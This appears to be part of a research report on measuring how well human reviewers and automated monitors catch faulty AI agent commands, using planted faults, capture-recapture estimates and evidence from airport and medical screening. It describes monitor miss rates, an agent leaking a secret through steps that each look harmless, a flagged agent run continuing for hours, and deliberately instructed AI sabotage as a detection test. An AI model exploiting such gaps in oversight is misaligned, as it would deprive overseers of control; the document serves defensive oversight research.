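Severity also depends on whether someone can undo the action. The deleted branches may be easy to restore if a colleague still has a copy, but nobody can take back a leaked password. Undoing an action may also not fix its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The model judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, it traced the fault to the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

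Some errors are not visible in any single action. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step can look harmless to a person who reviews it in isolation. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run and became visible much later. By then, a reviewer may be approving actions that follow sensibly from a mistaken plan.

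On the other hand, a single mistake can produce several faulty actions, which gives the checker several chances to catch it. If one misunderstanding leads to ten faulty actions and the checker has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each, the probability of catching at least one is 77%. But the chances aren't independent if the checker is approving by reflex, and the first action may do the damage before the checker catches a later one.

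The catch rate can change as checkers learn, as it did in the silent-defect experiment after participants saw what they had missed. But at a catch rate of 13.6%, each of the 20 developers would stop a faulty action only about once in 74 working days, and might never hear about the faulty actions they approved. An automated check can be improved without each user having to learn. After Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

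## Planted errors and other ways to measure and raise the catch rate

Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check with planted attacks, and a company can test its human reviewers the same way. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, such a test of the employees who review what AI monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work, and Anthropic gave its planted commands to paid testers.

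### How many planted faults a team needs

A planted command should look like an ordinary request but must never run, whatever the checker answers. The team logs every decision on these commands. If checkers catch a share c of n planted faults, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)

The margin of error is widest when the catch rate is 50%. At that rate, 96 planted faults give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and halving it takes about 384 faults. If checkers catch 13 of 96, the margin is about 7 points. The formula fails when the catch rate is near 0% or 100%. If checkers catch all 96, it gives a margin of zero, although they could still be missing about 3% of such faults.

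The 20 developers answer 2,000 prompts a day, two of which are faulty. Planting ten faulty commands a day would give the team the 96 it needs in two weeks, but it would raise the share of faulty prompts from 0.1% to 0.6%, and people may catch a higher percentage of faults when faults are more common. Planting one per developer per week would take nearly five weeks but raise the share only to 0.3%.

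A team also learns little about each kind of fault from 96 planted ones. If it divides them equally among four kinds, the margin of error for each can reach 20 points. The mix of faults affects the result too. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI on everyday digital tasks, planted 472 faults, such as altered values and swapped citations. Its AI judge caught 428 (91%), and a simpler AI judge caught 381 (81%). Each caught 113 of the 116 citations swapped for one from a different site, so a test with only those faults would have rated the two judges equal.

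The better judge also flagged 14 of 120 unmodified items, so it was about 9.5 times as likely to approve an unmodified item as one with a planted error. The researchers didn't report how many unmodified items the simpler judge flagged, so it may have caught fewer faults partly because it required more evidence before flagging one. At permission prompts, ordinary requests can serve as the unmodified items, but someone has to check a sample of the rejected ones to see whether they were sound.

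The log should also include times. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. This would count as a success in a simple tally of catches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what people detect, how quickly and how well they intervene, and whether the system recovers.

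Some faults are hard to plant by swapping one command for another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, then counting how many attempts the organisation detects. The paper rates this test's feasibility as low to moderate because it needs a sealed-off copy of the real working environment.

### Fictional weapons at airports

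Many airports test their screeners during ordinary screening with a system called threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners get a message when they catch or miss a projected image, and when they raise an alarm over a bag without one.

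The best evidence that such scores are valid comes from a European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of these screeners. Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their results in the covert tests. That supports using planted faults to compare checkers, but it doesn't show that people catch planted and real items at the same rate. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

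Ranking individuals takes many planted faults. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only when screeners caught fewer than 90% of the images on average. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which by their formula would take about 170 images. A developer who received one planted command a week would need more than three years to reach that number, and the agent would have changed many times by then. Planting at a low rate therefore works better for measuring a team than for judging its members.

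Planted items can also be too easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray. The airport's 88% catch rate may therefore partly reflect screeners' skill at spotting fakes. A planted command unrelated to the developer's task has the same weakness.

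People may also recognise the tester. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, describes covert tests that local staff of the TSA, the passenger screening agency, ran at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when a contractor ran the same kind of test. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since small airports struggled to find testers the screeners did not know. Reviewers on a software team might likewise recognise planted commands written by a close colleague.

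The measurements can also stop without anyone noticing. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from projected images, partly because the TSA had turned the feature off on new machines with incompatible software. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete data as implemented.

### Estimating real faults from two reviewers

Planted faults measure only how well people find planted faults. For finished work, a team can also estimate the number of real ones by having two people review it separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many of a second catch carry a mark. For faults, the estimate is

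total faults ≈ n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults, a second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If those 24 are a fair sample of all the faults, the first reviewer's 30 are 75% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the two found 36, so about four remain. With numbers this small, chance could move the estimated total by about five faults in either direction. Someone also has to confirm the findings, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If six of the first reviewer's 30 were false alarms that the second did not share, the estimated total would fall to 32.

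The formula assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, the estimated total is too low. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 75 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 25 hard ones. Each finds 70, and 61 are on both lists. The estimate is 70 × 70 / 61, or about 80. The reviewers have already found 79 between them, so only one fault appears to remain when there are really 21, and each reviewer's catch rate appears to be 87% instead of 70%.

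The formula can be tested on Anthropic's planted commands because their true total, 1,053, is known. People rejected 143 of them, the automated check blocked 937, and 137 were in both groups. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978, which is fairly close. But people and the automated check together stopped 943, so the formula implies that 35 commands got past both, when 110 did.

The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer looks for security problems and the other for confusing screens, because their lists will hardly overlap. Both should therefore look for the same kinds of fault.

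The method is impractical for permission prompts. If there are two faulty commands a day and each of two independent checkers catches 13.6% of them, it would take nearly two years for both to catch the same 18 commands, even if both saw every prompt.

### Whether planted faults improve detection

Planting faults makes them more common, which could counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, reports four experiments on this. In the first, 102 students searched displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

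The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When the added displays contained only one letter, students became no better at finding the other. In the fourth experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the added displays, and students' catch rate for it rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their catch rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

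Eye tracking suggests why. Students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but they did not examine more of the display. Developers who regularly see planted deletions might similarly get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing that an agent is about to publish a password. The measured catch rate would then rise more than the real one, unless the team kept varying the planted errors.

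The added displays also raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, the team with 2,000 prompts would have to plant more than 600 faulty commands a day. Planting ten a day is enough to measure the catch rate but will probably do little to make faults seem common. Feedback could still help, since students who received it found more targets overall, although planted letters helped even without it. The researchers recommend telling people immediately when they miss a target.

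Simulated breast screening gave a less favourable result. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people viewed each image and a third resolved disagreements. In the other, only one person made the first search of each image, and the time saved went into extra images that always contained a target. These "catch trials" raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people probably found more targets with catch trials, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. People were about equally good at telling images with a target from those without under both arrangements, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

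Only 14 people, mostly students, made the first searches in each experiment, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone undetected. The experiments also used double screening, itself a safeguard, as the comparison. Catch trials mainly made people more willing to report a target. That is harmful in breast screening, where each false alarm worries a healthy woman, but it might be worthwhile when reviewing agents' commands, where false alarms do less harm.

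Chen and Howe also summarise experiments with short bursts of images in which half contained a target. In a simulated baggage search, the bursts eliminated the extra misses that occurred because targets were rare, but increased false alarms. They also improved sensitivity among airport screeners and laboratory staff who check cells for cervical cancer. However, the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

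The effect of threat image projection on detection is less certain. Research cited in the probe-trial paper found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners called the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

Planted faults also make it possible to reward catches. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images. Larger rewards for rare targets helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, though some earlier studies found no benefit. But rewards would give checkers a reason to learn what planted faults look like.

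The closest evidence on AI agents comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants resolved more silent defects after the researchers showed them what they had missed.

### Changing the review itself

Four other changes might raise the catch rate, but the evidence for each has a gap where AI agents are concerned.

| Change | What researchers measured | In whom | With AI agents |
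|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a specific comparison | Wrong-patient errors caught rose from 15% to 80% | 10 nurses in a simulation | A checklist of requirements and assumptions brought no gain (13 of 24 wrong answers caught either way) |
| Send fewer, riskier requests | Refusals of dangerous apps fell from 87% to 64% as requests repeated | 102 students | In use, but with no published catch rate for the remaining prompts |
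| Approve plans instead of steps | Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts | Claude Code users | In use, but nobody has counted the faulty plans |
| Add tests that expose silent defects | People recognised 30 of 35 defects once they had the evidence | 36 people using a coding agent | Tried only indirectly, since participants had to think of the tests |

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had already filled in the checklist, whereas the nurses had to compare two things themselves. A closer equivalent to the nurses' checklist would be to ask the developer, before showing the command, whether the old branches are on the server or on their own machine. Deciding first did not help people who were judging heart sounds with an AI, but this developer would know something the agent does not. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt.

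The probe-trial paper describes a visual search experiment in which people chose the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether the target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people now picked something in every display, including those without a target. When other researchers added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item, the effect returned. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect. Asking a developer to name the riskiest of ten commands might therefore ensure that they read all ten, but not that they stop the dangerous one.

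Sending reviewers fewer requests has the broadest indirect support, from the findings on time, repetition and rarity. But the program that filters the requests may remove the faults reviewers would have found most easily, so their catch rate on the rest could still be low.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. A developer might correctly approve a plan to delete old branches from the server, and the agent might then use a pattern that also matches a branch in use. Approving plans can therefore replace approving each step only if something else checks the commands.

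The most direct evidence from work with agents is for tests. If a test always exposed the defect, and people recognised it as often as those participants did, they would notice about 86% of silent defects. That estimate may be too high, because people who think of the right test may also be better at interpreting its result. But a test that fails with a clear message needs less interpretation than a wrong number in a bill. To write that test, someone still has to decide in advance that refunds should reduce what a member owes.

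A team can use planted faults to test whether any of these changes works for its own checkers. It could randomly choose half of its developers to get the new kind of prompt, and plant the same commands for both halves. It would need about 130 planted commands in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 14% to 28%. At ten a day, the trial would take a little over five weeks.
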